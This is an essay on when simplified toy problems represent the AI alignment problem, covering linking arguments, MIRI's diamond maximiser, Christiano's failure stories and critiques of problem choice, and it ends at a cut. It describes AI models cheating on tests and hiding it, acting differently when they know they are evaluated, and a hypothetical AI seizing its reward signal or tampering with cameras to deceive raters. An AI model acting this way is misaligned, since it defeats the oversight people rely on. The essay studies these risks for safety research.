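# When toy problems stop representing the AI alignment problem

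## What a toy problem is and how it can represent a larger one

A toy problem is a simplified, precisely stated problem that researchers study in place of a harder one. The harder problem, or the real system behind it, is the target. The practice is common across the sciences. The stand-in may be a theory with simpler mathematics than the real one, or a real thing that is easier to work with; *Toy Models* (2024), a blog post on how academics work, gives nematodes, fruit flies and college students as examples. Physicists and philosophers mostly speak of toy models. A toy model is the simplified system, and a toy problem is a question about that system.

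Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use toy problems partly because they cannot yet study what worries them most in its full form.

### The risk, and why direct study is hard

The worry is that a capable AI system will pursue aims its developers did not intend, and will hide this or resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a system misaligned and says it might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses "scheming" only for covert misalignment. Deceptive alignment is a special case, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Holden Karnofsky considers the extreme case, in which AI systems take over the world from humans entirely. Experts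 disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and some consider it implausible.

Ordinary misbehaviour is easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in capability tests and that models did not reliably admit it. Evidence of the larger risk, loss of control, is only partial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes recent experiments on loss of control as evidence about component capabilities, such as self-replication or resistance to shutdown, and not as evidence that current systems can escape control. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, end of November 2026) reviewed incidents with the newest models and found "sparks of scheming", pieces of the reasoning and motivation behind scheming that do not yet form a coherent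 whole. If *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is right that the misaligned personas seen so far are the easy version of that problem, then success against them tells us rather little about the hard version.

Testing a model can also change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence at the start that said the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. peralice calls this result very tentative, as it comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models on long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All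 six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true. The two findings may fit together, since peralice's sentence also named what the benchmark measured. Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use, and researchers cannot correct for this by assuming that models always behave better when tested.

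Repairs are similarly hard to judge. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model of training to show that a penalty on detected cheating can favour concealed cheating over honest work. A developer who sees the cheating disappear may therefore have stopped it or only stopped detecting it. Hochberg's model is itself a toy, and it illustrates why people build them, because it isolates a mechanism that would be very hard to identify in a large model whose motives nobody can observe directly.

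Several research programmes rely on substitutes of this kind. A theory-first agenda seeks a solution on paper before, or alongside, experiments on real systems. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, decide and trust its successors. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, for example, divides alignment into parts and lists building a toy model and analysing an "unbounded agent" (one with no limit on its computing power) among the ways to make progress on a part. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation in its weights and activations. They study real networks but often start with tiny ones, where they can check an explanation completely.

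### A falling ball

In a vacuum, the time a dropped ball takes to fall three metres depends only on height and gravity. It is t = √(2h/g) = √(6/9.81), or about 0.78 seconds. This is a toy problem that represents a larger target problem, the ball's fall through the air in a room. Leaving out the air is an idealisation, which means that researchers deliberately omit or falsify a feature of the target.

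*Using math in physics* (Redish, 2020) gives figures for real drops from about that height. An iron sphere ten centimetres across lands in about 0.8 seconds, as the formula predicts, while a Styrofoam sphere of the same size takes about 1.4 seconds. Although the formula is useless for a feather, its error doesn't grow steadily as the sphere gets lighter. Aluminium and wood spheres land at almost the same instant as the iron one, and air has hardly any noticeable effect until the sphere has less than a few percent of the iron one's mass.

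Applying the vacuum formula to a steel or iron ball requires a linking argument, which gives the reasons why a result about the toy problem is informative about the target. In this case, the argument is that drag is small compared with the ball's weight. Drag depends on a ball's size, shape and speed, while its weight depends on its mass. The iron ball weighs about 37 newtons. At the 7.7 metres per second it reaches after three metres, the drag on it is roughly 0.13 newtons, a third of one percent of its weight, so leaving drag out barely changes the result. On a feather falling through the same air, drag grows to match the weight almost at once, and the feather drifts down at a steady speed. Whether "no air" is a good idealisation therefore depends on what is falling, how far it falls, and how accurate the answer needs to be, as well as on the air itself.

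A good linking argument therefore includes the range of conditions under which the toy problem's result applies to the larger one. Physics students learn to calculate the electric field of an infinitely large charged sheet, although no such sheet exists. Redish explains that the result holds to within a few percent for a real flat sheet as long as its edges are at least twenty times further away than the point of interest.

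More often the argument is left unstated, as are many of the idealisations. Redish examines a textbook exercise in which a clay pellet hits a block on a spring. The exercise states three simplifications (no friction, a rigid support, a level table), and Redish finds four more that a student must make before calculating anything, including that the collision takes no time. The statistician Charles Geyer, quoted in the blog post *Toy problems*, warns that readers may draw false conclusions unless the writer takes great care to point out which features of a toy problem resemble real applications and which do not. The usual definitions do not help much here. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defines a toy model as a simplified version of a system that keeps only the elements essential to a theoretical question, but the linking argument has to establish which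 elements those are.

### Three roles

The value of a result on a toy problem depends on how the toy problem is logically related to the larger one. The two can be related in at least three ways, which support quite different conclusions.

A toy problem may be a **necessary subproblem**, one that anyone able to solve the target problem must also be able to solve. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced nine "gridworlds", chessboard-like worlds in which a simple agent can behave safely or unsafely. A general method for keeping AI systems open to correction ought to work in a gridworld with an off-switch that the agent can disable. If it fails there, its inventors have learned with little effort that the method has a serious problem. If it works, they have overcome one difficulty, but the target remains unsolved because it has others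 that the gridworld lacks. A proof that no method can solve a necessary subproblem would be much more informative than one method's failure, since it would rule out solving the target as well. Not having found a solution to the subproblem yet shows only that the target is also out of reach for now.

The claim that solving a toy problem is necessary for solving the larger one needs an argument, and it is not enough that the toy problem looks simpler. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, the alignment theorist Paul Christiano replaced machine learning with a hypothetical optimiser called Opt and asked how one might align it, a problem he described as "similar-but-slightly-simpler". The discussion under the post includes the question of why this should be easier if both Opt and the learning system are treated as black boxes. Conversely, if Opt is a black box and a neural network is not,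 someone might align the network by looking inside it and never need to solve the problem for Opt.

Or the target may **reduce** to the toy problem, meaning that a solution to the toy problem can be turned into a solution to the target. For example, finding the median of a list reduces to sorting it, because the median is the middle entry of the sorted list. Sorting n numbers by comparing them takes on the order of n log n comparisons, whereas a faster method finds the median in a number of steps proportional to n. The difficulty of sorting therefore sets an upper limit on the difficulty of finding a median, but it does not show that finding one is equally hard.

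Much theory-first work on alignment has this shape because it aims at the worst case, meaning performance on the hardest permitted input, rather than performance averaged over a stated distribution of inputs. In *My research methodology* Christiano looks for training algorithms for which nobody can tell any plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. A practical algorithm of this kind would cover whatever situation arises, provided that the situation was among those considered. Christiano also expects the work to go faster, since thinking up one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. He grants that this is a "much higher bar" and may be impossible to clear. Even if it is impossible, real systems might never encounter the contrived case that defeats every algorithm, and a method that fails there could still be good enough, so failing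 at an artificially hard toy problem does not show that the target problem is hard.

If solving a toy problem were both necessary and sufficient for solving the larger problem, the toy problem would be a restatement of the larger one. A restatement can still be progress if it is easier to think about, but most toy problems meet at most one of the two conditions.

In the loosest relation, the toy problem is a **source of concepts or methods**, and nobody claims that its solution transfers. *Emergence* (2025), a survey covering fields from physics to sociology, describes toy models as a way to find out what is possible and says they need not correspond to any real system. Success shows that a mechanism can produce an effect, or that a method can work at least once. Only evidence about the target can show whether the mechanism operates there. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger,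 Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) similarly distinguish possible from actual explanations. Hochberg's result is an example of this relation, since it shows how penalties could lead to concealment but not that they have done so in any particular model.

Failure on a toy problem is stronger evidence against a method than against a phenomenon. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay by a neuroscientist, describes researchers who used an artificial network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a false picture of how a network works. This could happen if two connections can each do a job alone, because cutting either one would change nothing and both would look idle. The researchers devised a method that silences combinations instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. If an analysis fails on a network in which every part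 is known, there is little reason to expect it to work on a large one. But a phenomenon that does not appear in a small network may still appear in a larger one.

People who propose toy problems do not always know which of these roles they are claiming for them. *Modeling AI control with humans* sets out a toy problem about combining components that each maximise a reward. Its author thinks the problem is a really good first step, but says that whether a solution would carry over to the real problem is "a lot murkier". That description suits a toy problem used as a source of concepts, but it would be a poor basis for claiming to have solved part of alignment.

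### Three ways the link can fail

Sometimes a toy problem never represented the larger one. The vacuum formula, for example, was always wrong for a feather falling through air. Such an error can last a long time, as research on laboratory mice shows. *The pea the mouse and the LLM* defends the use of small systems but acknowledges that many treatments that succeed in mice fail in people. In alignment, this is a concern for toy problems that share little more than a name with the target. An "off-switch" in a gridworld is just a square, and an agent that learns to leave it alone may have learned nothing relevant to a system that can understand what being switched off would mean for its plans.

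In other cases the link holds for typical solutions but fails for the one somebody finds. Suppose an engineer uses the vacuum problem to design the cheapest object that will fall three metres in 0.8 seconds. Every object does so in a vacuum, so the cheapest design is the one with the least material, say a scrap of foil. Ignoring air resistance was harmless for iron balls, but the search for a cheap design led to the objects for which it matters. The same can happen with the gridworlds. If the right behaviour is "walk to the goal and do not touch the switch", a programmer can write that rule by hand and solve the world without any method for making agents correctable. A scheme in which a human inspects every possible action would also work on a small board, but it has no counterpart for a model that writes software. The remedy in such cases is to put back the feature that the solution exploits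 and try again. If the link never held, that may not be enough, and the earlier results are no longer evidence about the target.

The last possibility is that the target changes while the toy problem stays the same. If the iron ball is dropped from an aeroplane at 9,000 metres instead of from a raised hand, it gathers so much speed that drag comes to rival its weight, and the same formula gives a badly wrong answer. AI models can change in this way from one release to the next. When peralice gave the extra sentence about a benchmark to Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, the cheating rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. A toy model in which an agent ignores being told that it is in a test would have described Fable 5.1 tolerably well on that task, but it would have misdescribed Fable 5.2. Such failures are easy to miss when looking only at the theory, because every proof about the toy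 problem is still correct.

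## Choosing the problem

A toy problem can fail to represent the alignment problem from the day somebody picks it. Theory-first researchers have described two procedures for picking one. Both make the alignment problem easier in some respect and keep whatever is still hard, but they differ in what they make easier.

### Asking what would still be hard

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares explained how he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for agent foundations, found open problems. They imagined that building a beneficial AI was far simpler than it is, and asked what they still couldn't solve. For example, they might assume they had lots of computing power and replace human values with a very simple goal.

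They then applied three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could do productive mathematics on it straight away; uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to deal with it anyway; and critical, meaning that nobody could safely hand it to a machine before people had solved it themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, consider program verification crucial for reliable software but leave it out because an active community already works on it. They would leave computer vision to a capable automated engineer. They would not delegate the design of AI that tolerates its programmers' mistakes, because a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted with that work. They also want work that helps with aligned systems in particular, because they fear that powerful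 AI will otherwise arrive long before the tools for using it safely. What people can delegate depends on how good AI is at research and how much people trust it, so a list from 2015 would need redoing now.

Soares calls the filters mostly uncontroversial. He expects people to dispute the claim that asking the question identifies problems whose solutions will make AI safer whatever its architecture. This claim is a very broad linking argument because it covers machines that nobody has designed yet.

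### A machine that makes diamonds

Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond is defined exactly, as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. What Python program should the computer's owner write?

A program with unlimited computing power can solve some problems by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures, asks questions about them and prints a score for each answer. To learn to score well, the program treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It discards those that conflict with its observations so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then picks the plan with the highest expected score.

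In the standard version, a hypothesis of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ. Say two hypotheses survive, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has 2² = 4 times the weight of the longer, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. If they predict scores of 6 and 1 for plan A, and 4 and 5 for plan B, plan A is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0 and plan B is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, so the program chooses plan A. It uses only the length and output of each hypothesis, which is why the box has to be indestructible. If some plan would break the box open and fix the score at its maximum, an exhaustive search will find that plan and choose it.

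Soares divides the machine's job into modelling the world, predicting what each plan would lead to, and ranking the predicted futures. The machine isn't given a score for diamond, so to rank the futures it has to count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms in each one. But its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nothing marks which of their bits stand for carbon. Even if somebody labelled the carbon atoms in one model, the labels would have to keep working when the machine changed its model of physics. It might start with a model made of atoms and later replace it with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which a covalent bond is no longer a basic item. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

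A supervisor could supply the missing score by pressing a button whenever the machine makes diamond. But the machine would then be maximising button presses, and Soares and Fallenstein expect a strong maximiser of such a signal to seize control of the signal.

Some difficulty therefore remains even without limits on computing or disputes about values. In a later post, Soares wrote that people still had basically no idea how to direct a highly capable AI at diamond. He argued that directing one at truthfulness would be harder, because defining truthfulness involves the operators' state of mind and which translations of the AI's concepts would mislead them. On this view, diamond-making is a necessary subproblem of alignment. That follows if an aligned AI must pursue some feature of the world with great power and without supervision, but it is less clear if the AI only carries out steps people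 have checked. In the 2015 piece, Soares mentions that other researchers hoped to reduce alignment to reliably predicting human behaviour, and they would have listed different problems.

### What chess shows about unlimited computing

Soares uses an example from chess history to explain why a program that nobody could run is worth considering. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating engine necessarily follows from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from the position.

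In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, according to *Unbounded analysis*, an article on this style of research. The computer then works backwards from the finished games. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. Repeating this step eventually shows whether the opening position is a win, a loss or a draw.

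The full search tree for chess is far too big for any real computer. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, only in 1997, and by then programmers had added several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. But Poe did not have the idea of a search tree, and without it a programmer could hardly start. Soares infers that if people cannot say how they would write a program for an arbitrarily large computer, they probably lack concepts they would need to write a practical program.

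Any method that works on a real computer also works on a bigger one, so a problem with no solution under unlimited computing has no solution at all. The further advice to look for the unlimited solution *first* is a claim about how research goes. Chess is a favourable case for it because the rules define winning exactly, whereas in the diamond problem the difficulty is telling the machine what counts as success. Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields application came before theory, and argue only that certain theoretical insights have to come first in safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill people.

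Unlimited computing can also remove the difficulty being studied. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that decides whether to trust a successor by simulating it exactly. The agent must then be larger than its successor, which rules out the interesting case of a successor at least as capable as the agent. (MIRI's attempts at that case led to results on trust and on uncertainty about mathematics.) In other cases, the difficulty remains, but only as a symbol that nobody knows how to compute. A diamond program with a line that reads "count the diamond" looks complete until someone tries to write the function. The article's warning sign for both mistakes is a paper that was too easy to write. For an empty solution, it recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed and making that a new requirement.

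### Proposing an algorithm and breaking it

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a repeating worst-case search. The researcher looks for a plausible story in which a training method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, then uses that story to design the next method. A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that developers who use it would fall behind those who don't.

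The first proposal is plain human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any sequence of its actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. One available plan is to gain influence in ways that the predictive model captures but people don't notice, then use that influence to tamper with the cameras. The faked video looks better than any real future, so the search selects that plan. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the method because nothing he knows about the world rules it out.

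The next idea, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants, which could point out consequences that a person would miss. In the story for this idea, training on a huge number of videos has produced a model of physics that also predicts events off screen, such as what code is running on some computer. Finding that model took far more work than the AI can do in any one run, and the intermediate results are too many to store, so the work can't be split into pieces for assistants to redo and explain. Developers need to use the model to compete commercially, but they can't tell whether a plan involves off-screen events that end with someone hacking the cameras.

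Imitative generalisation is a response to this. Researchers search among models that a human can understand, perhaps with help, and choose one that seems plausible to the human and lets the human predict the data, instead of letting training find any model that predicts the videos. In Christiano's counter-story, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data off the simulation. A human who wants to predict the videos equally well needs all of the atomic facts. Any further statement, such as which atoms make up a person, makes the model longer without improving its predictions. If such statements take 20 bits, then under the weighting from the diamond example, the model that includes them starts at a disadvantage of 2^20, or about a million to one, and no video ever makes up the difference. The search therefore leaves out the facts that people need to notice a hacked camera.

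Christiano found this story inconsistent because a computer cannot run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. In his repaired version, the AI has to reason about some things in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or alien, and people would have the same trouble translating them. He judged that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to improving the algorithm.

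What he does next depends on where he is stuck:

- If no failure story comes to mind, he fills in more details of the algorithm, since a concrete algorithm is easier to break. A fully precise one that still survives is ready for someone to build and test.
- If every algorithm looks doomed, he fills in the details of the stories instead. A story may turn out to contradict a fact about the world, and he can then add that fact as an explicit assumption.
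- If neither helps, he tries to merge the stories into one argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would count that as a kind of success too, because it would show which extra assumptions a working method needs.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

### When a failure story is good enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the general method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to justify going back to designing algorithms. Years earlier, people had objected to iterated amplification by asking how it would train an AI to translate between two languages if the human helpers knew only one of them. Shah saw the later story about off-screen knowledge as mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, so he asked what had changed.

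Christiano replied that he counts a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar". He had always had some failure story for iterated amplification. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed new ingredients.

Shah compares the procedure to a counterexample-guided loop, a technique from computer science. The aim is to show that "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, P(*x*, *y*)", where *x* is an alignment method, *y* is a way the world might be, and P(*x*, *y*) means that the method is safe in that world. One picks an *x*, looks for a *y* that breaks it, and adds that *y* to a list. The next *x* has to work for everything on the list, and the loop ends when nobody can find another *y*. In software, a program can often check whether a proposed *y* is a counterexample,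 but in Christiano's version people have to judge. Shah pointed out that one could answer every proposal with the same worry, that nobody fully controls what patterns of thought a model learns. Christiano wants a story that also explains which model training produced, why it did well in training and why it then does something terrible. He agreed that deciding when to stop adding details takes discretion, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time. Shah doubted that he could reproduce those judgements himself. Two careful people could therefore follow this procedure and end up working on different problems.

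The models in these stories are far simpler than real networks, which do not simulate atoms or derive theorems from a short list of axioms. Christiano gives two reasons to take them seriously. The first is that powerful models will probably do things that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence, and physical modelling at some level of detail, among much else. The second is that he knows of no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. In a large, messy network it is easier to find some part with a given good property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can understand, but harder to make sure that every part has it. He thinks a method is more likely to work on simple models and fail on complex ones than the reverse, and in that case he would start with the simple ones and move on. He treats handling the simple cases as necessary. When a commenter worried that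 solutions to toy cases would not work in practice, Christiano answered that no algorithm yet handled them all, and that it was an open question how close such an algorithm would be to a real solution.

### What the procedures leave out

MIRI's question assumes unlimited computing power and simple values, while Christiano keeps the limits on computing. A search through all possible programs would fail his test because nobody could compete by using it. Because he aims at the worst case, he sets aside evidence about how neural networks learn, including which solutions training tends to find and how these change as models grow. He also lowers the goal from an AI with the right values to one that does at least roughly what people want.

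Even so, the two procedures run into much the same obstacle. The diamond machine cannot find carbon in an arbitrary program, and the human rater cannot find the hacked camera in an atom-by-atom model. In both cases, a model makes excellent predictions, but its concepts do not match those used to state the goal. This suggests that neither simplification created the difficulty, although the evidence is not very strong because these researchers read and argue with one another.

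*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project, offers a third, more academic version. It sorts problems by the stage at which learning can go wrong. For instance, a training run may settle into a bad state, a model may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, or the reward may fail to capture what people want. Under each stage, it separates established subproblems from questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work, which helps a newcomer apply the "uncrowded" filter. It also asks for toy problems directly, including the simplest settings in which a failure on unfamiliar inputs is the most likely result of training.

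AISI's agenda aims to restore much of what MIRI's simplifications remove. Older models of ideal agents assume unlimited computing, perfectly observed rewards or a clean separation between the agent and its environment, and AISI points out that none of these assumptions holds for frontier systems. It asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware. It also poses a problem close to the diamond problem, called "hidden rewards". The true reward depends on a state of the world that the agent never sees directly. The agent gets only observations and an occasional label, such as a human's preference between two outcomes, and the problem is to find the conditions under which it can learn the true reward.

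An agent might fail to learn R* if, for example, diamond and cut glass look identical on camera and the person who supplies the labels sees only the camera feed. A reward that gives 1 for diamond and 0 for glass would then fit every label as well as a reward that gives 1 for both, so no amount of such data could show which is right. AISI therefore also asks whether an agent could at least learn upper and lower limits on R* that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. In this example, the limits for glass would be 0 and 1, and an agent that went by the lower limit would have no reason to make glass. This question is narrower than Soares's, but a mathematician can start on it today, and a proof either way would include the conditions under which it holds.

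### Easy problems and important ones

MIRI's first filter is whether researchers can start on a problem today, and John Wentworth thinks the field gives this far too much weight. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he retells the joke about the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

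In Wentworth's main explanation, two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months working in good faith on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, which later became the basis for much of the work at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces "toy but tangible outputs", so he continues and his funders keep funding him. Because output is easier to see than relevance, after some years the field consists mostly of people like Bob. Wentworth adds that people flinch from the hard core of a problem. Someone who glimpses it and sees no way to begin will drift back to an easier part, and may then introduce a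 simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it.

Soares had made a similar complaint, predicting "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard. Neither he nor Wentworth proves the complaint is correct. Wentworth says he takes it as given and concedes that, under his model, the easy problems could happen to be the right ones.

One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that people reason badly through long chains of abstraction without outside correction, and that a tractable problem at least shows them when they are wrong. Another observes that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be mistaken, and guesses that stubbornly pursuing a wrong problem has done as much harm as chasing easy ones. A defender of debate objects to the choice of example, arguing that no theorem rules out that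 whole approach and that Bob may simply have refused to give up at the first obstacle.

Theory also has its attractions. One critic, who calls agent foundations "a castle in the clouds", admits to having stayed with it too long because speculating is fun and running experiments is drudgery. This somewhat weakens the idea that theorists are the ones facing the hard parts. A theorem is also a tangible output, so Wentworth's selection effect would favor an elegant but irrelevant one just as it favors Bob's toy results.

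Choosing problems for their tractability can reduce the share that are relevant to the risk. Suppose 20 of 200 candidate problems are relevant, and 10% of those 20 are tractable, compared with 50% of the other 180. Selecting only the tractable problems keeps 2 relevant ones and 90 irrelevant ones, so the relevant share falls from 10% to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the share falls whenever relevant problems are less tractable than the others.

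| Tractable among the 20 relevant | Tractable among the other 180 | Problems left | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2 + 90 = 92 | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 2 + 18 = 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 10 + 18 = 28 | 36% |

The share of relevant problems falls only because they pass the filter at a lower rate than irrelevant ones. If both kinds were equally tractable, the share would stay the same however strict the filter was. The odds that a surviving problem is relevant equal the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. Here that is 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45, or 2 relevant problems to 90 irrelevant ones. Anyone who accepts Wentworth's charge therefore has to believe that it is harder to make progress on problems that matter than on problems that don't. That is plausible, if only because the easy problems that matter tend to get solved and leave the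 list, but it is an empirical claim, and the dispute is largely about whether it is true.

The same numbers show roughly how effective feedback would have to be for the reply about feedback to work. Suppose people sometimes discover, after working on a problem for a while, that it is irrelevant, and then drop it. To get back to a 10% share, they would have to identify and drop 72 of the 90 irrelevant problems, or four in five. The feedback would also have to be about relevance. Bob gets plenty of feedback, but all of it is about whether his toy results work.

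The calculation treats tractability as fixed, but toy problems are meant to increase it. The filter removed 18 relevant problems because nobody could make progress on them as they stood. If researchers could make half of those tractable by simplifying them, while keeping them relevant, there would be 11 relevant problems among 101, and the share would be back to about 11%. MIRI's question and Christiano's failure stories are both attempts to do this. If the simplified versions lose their connection to the risk, they add to the 90 irrelevant problems, and the share stays at about 2%.

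## Stating in advance what a solution would show

A simplified problem that has lost its connection to the risk is hard to tell from one that has kept it, because the proofs are just as correct in both cases. It becomes easier if the researchers wrote down, before they started, what the connection was supposed to be. Five entries are enough:

1. What the toy problem leaves out. This includes omissions that people make without noticing, like the instantaneous collision in Redish's clay-pellet exercise.
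2. Why each omission should not matter, with a separate reason for each and the question for which that reason holds.
3. Which role the toy problem plays: a necessary subproblem, a problem to which the target reduces, or a source of concepts and methods.
4. What a solution predicts about a real system. It must be possible for the prediction to turn out false.
5. The stopping condition, a result, fixed in advance, that would lead the researchers to change or drop the toy problem.

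The model predicts that a ball dropped from three metres will fall for 0.78 seconds, and it would be reasonable to stop using the model if a timed drop differs from this by more than 5%. An iron ball would stay within that limit, but a Styrofoam ball, which takes 1.4 seconds, would not. Most of the effort goes into justifying what the model leaves out, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as a good justification.

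### Reasons for leaving something out

One reason to accept an omission is that the feature can be put back later. In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described Galilean idealisations, simplifications made to get a calculation started, and argued that scientists can improve the model by gradually restoring the complications. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses his example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as if it never moved, and he ignored relativity. The nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, so letting it move changes the predicted energies by about 0.05%. In the lowest orbit, the electron travels at about 1/137 of the speed of light, and the relativistic corrections are of the order of (1/137)², or 0.005%. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back. His version agrees with Bohr's when the electron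 is slow, but it also predicts a fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's model lacks. Because ignoring relativity barely changes the positions of the main lines but leaves out their fine structure, anyone justifying an omission should state which question the justification covers.

A Galilean idealisation is supported when its result survives in a more realistic model. McMullin also thought that a model's success in guiding such improvements was evidence that it fitted the real object. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, calls one version of this argument "a cheap way out". Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) object in *Deidealization* that scientists seldom begin with a complete picture and subtract from it, so they have no list of subtractions to reverse. Luo and Chua reply that scientists don't need the complete picture, only a somewhat less idealised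 model that shows under what conditions the simpler one works. Physicists had reason to place some trust in Bohr's model by the 1920s, long before anyone knew what was inside a proton. That is encouraging for alignment, where nobody has a complete description of the systems that cause the worry.

A proof that the omitted feature makes no difference would be a stronger reason. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, discuss models that explain their targets despite looking nothing like them. In one, particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Averaged over many particles, their motion reproduces the smooth flow of a fluid through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice argue that the grid explains this flow because physicists can show mathematically that the grid and the real fluid belong to a class of systems that behave alike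 on a large scale, and that the details in which these systems differ are irrelevant.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if the grid explains the water because both belong to the same class, then the water should explain the grid equally well, but no scientist uses the water to explain the grid. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that the thing to be explained is the pattern common to the whole class, so neither member explains the other. This answers the objection, but without the argument about the class, people can use the grid only to explore and calculate, not to explain any particular fluid. Someone who defends a toy problem as "minimal" therefore has to make that argument and cannot just point to similar results.

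Often neither kind of reason is available. Reutlinger and colleagues separate toy models that sit inside a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the Sun and a single planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so an astronomer knows exactly how to add the other planets. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation stands alone. Its agents, of two colours, live on a grid and move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. Segregated neighbourhoods soon form. A sociologist who wanted to add incomes to the model would have no established theory to work from. Schelling's model shows how segregation *can* arise among people without strongly racist attitudes. Showing that it *did* arise this way in Chicago would require evidence from Chicago that people followed something like this rule and that the omitted causes mattered little.

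Nguyen (2019) is more optimistic, arguing in *It's not a game* that a toy model can represent its target accurately without resembling it, by giving up precision for generality. But someone still has to explain how to interpret the model, and the entry on omissions is a good place to do it. Alignment has no theory of trained networks comparable to Newton's, so most of its toy problems are closer to Schelling's model than to the model of the Sun and one planet. Without evidence from real networks, these toy problems show only what could happen.

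### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a toy problem and gives enough of the reasoning behind it to fill in most of the five entries. An AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. It chooses its actions much as the AI in Christiano's first failure story does. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the SmartVault carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like.

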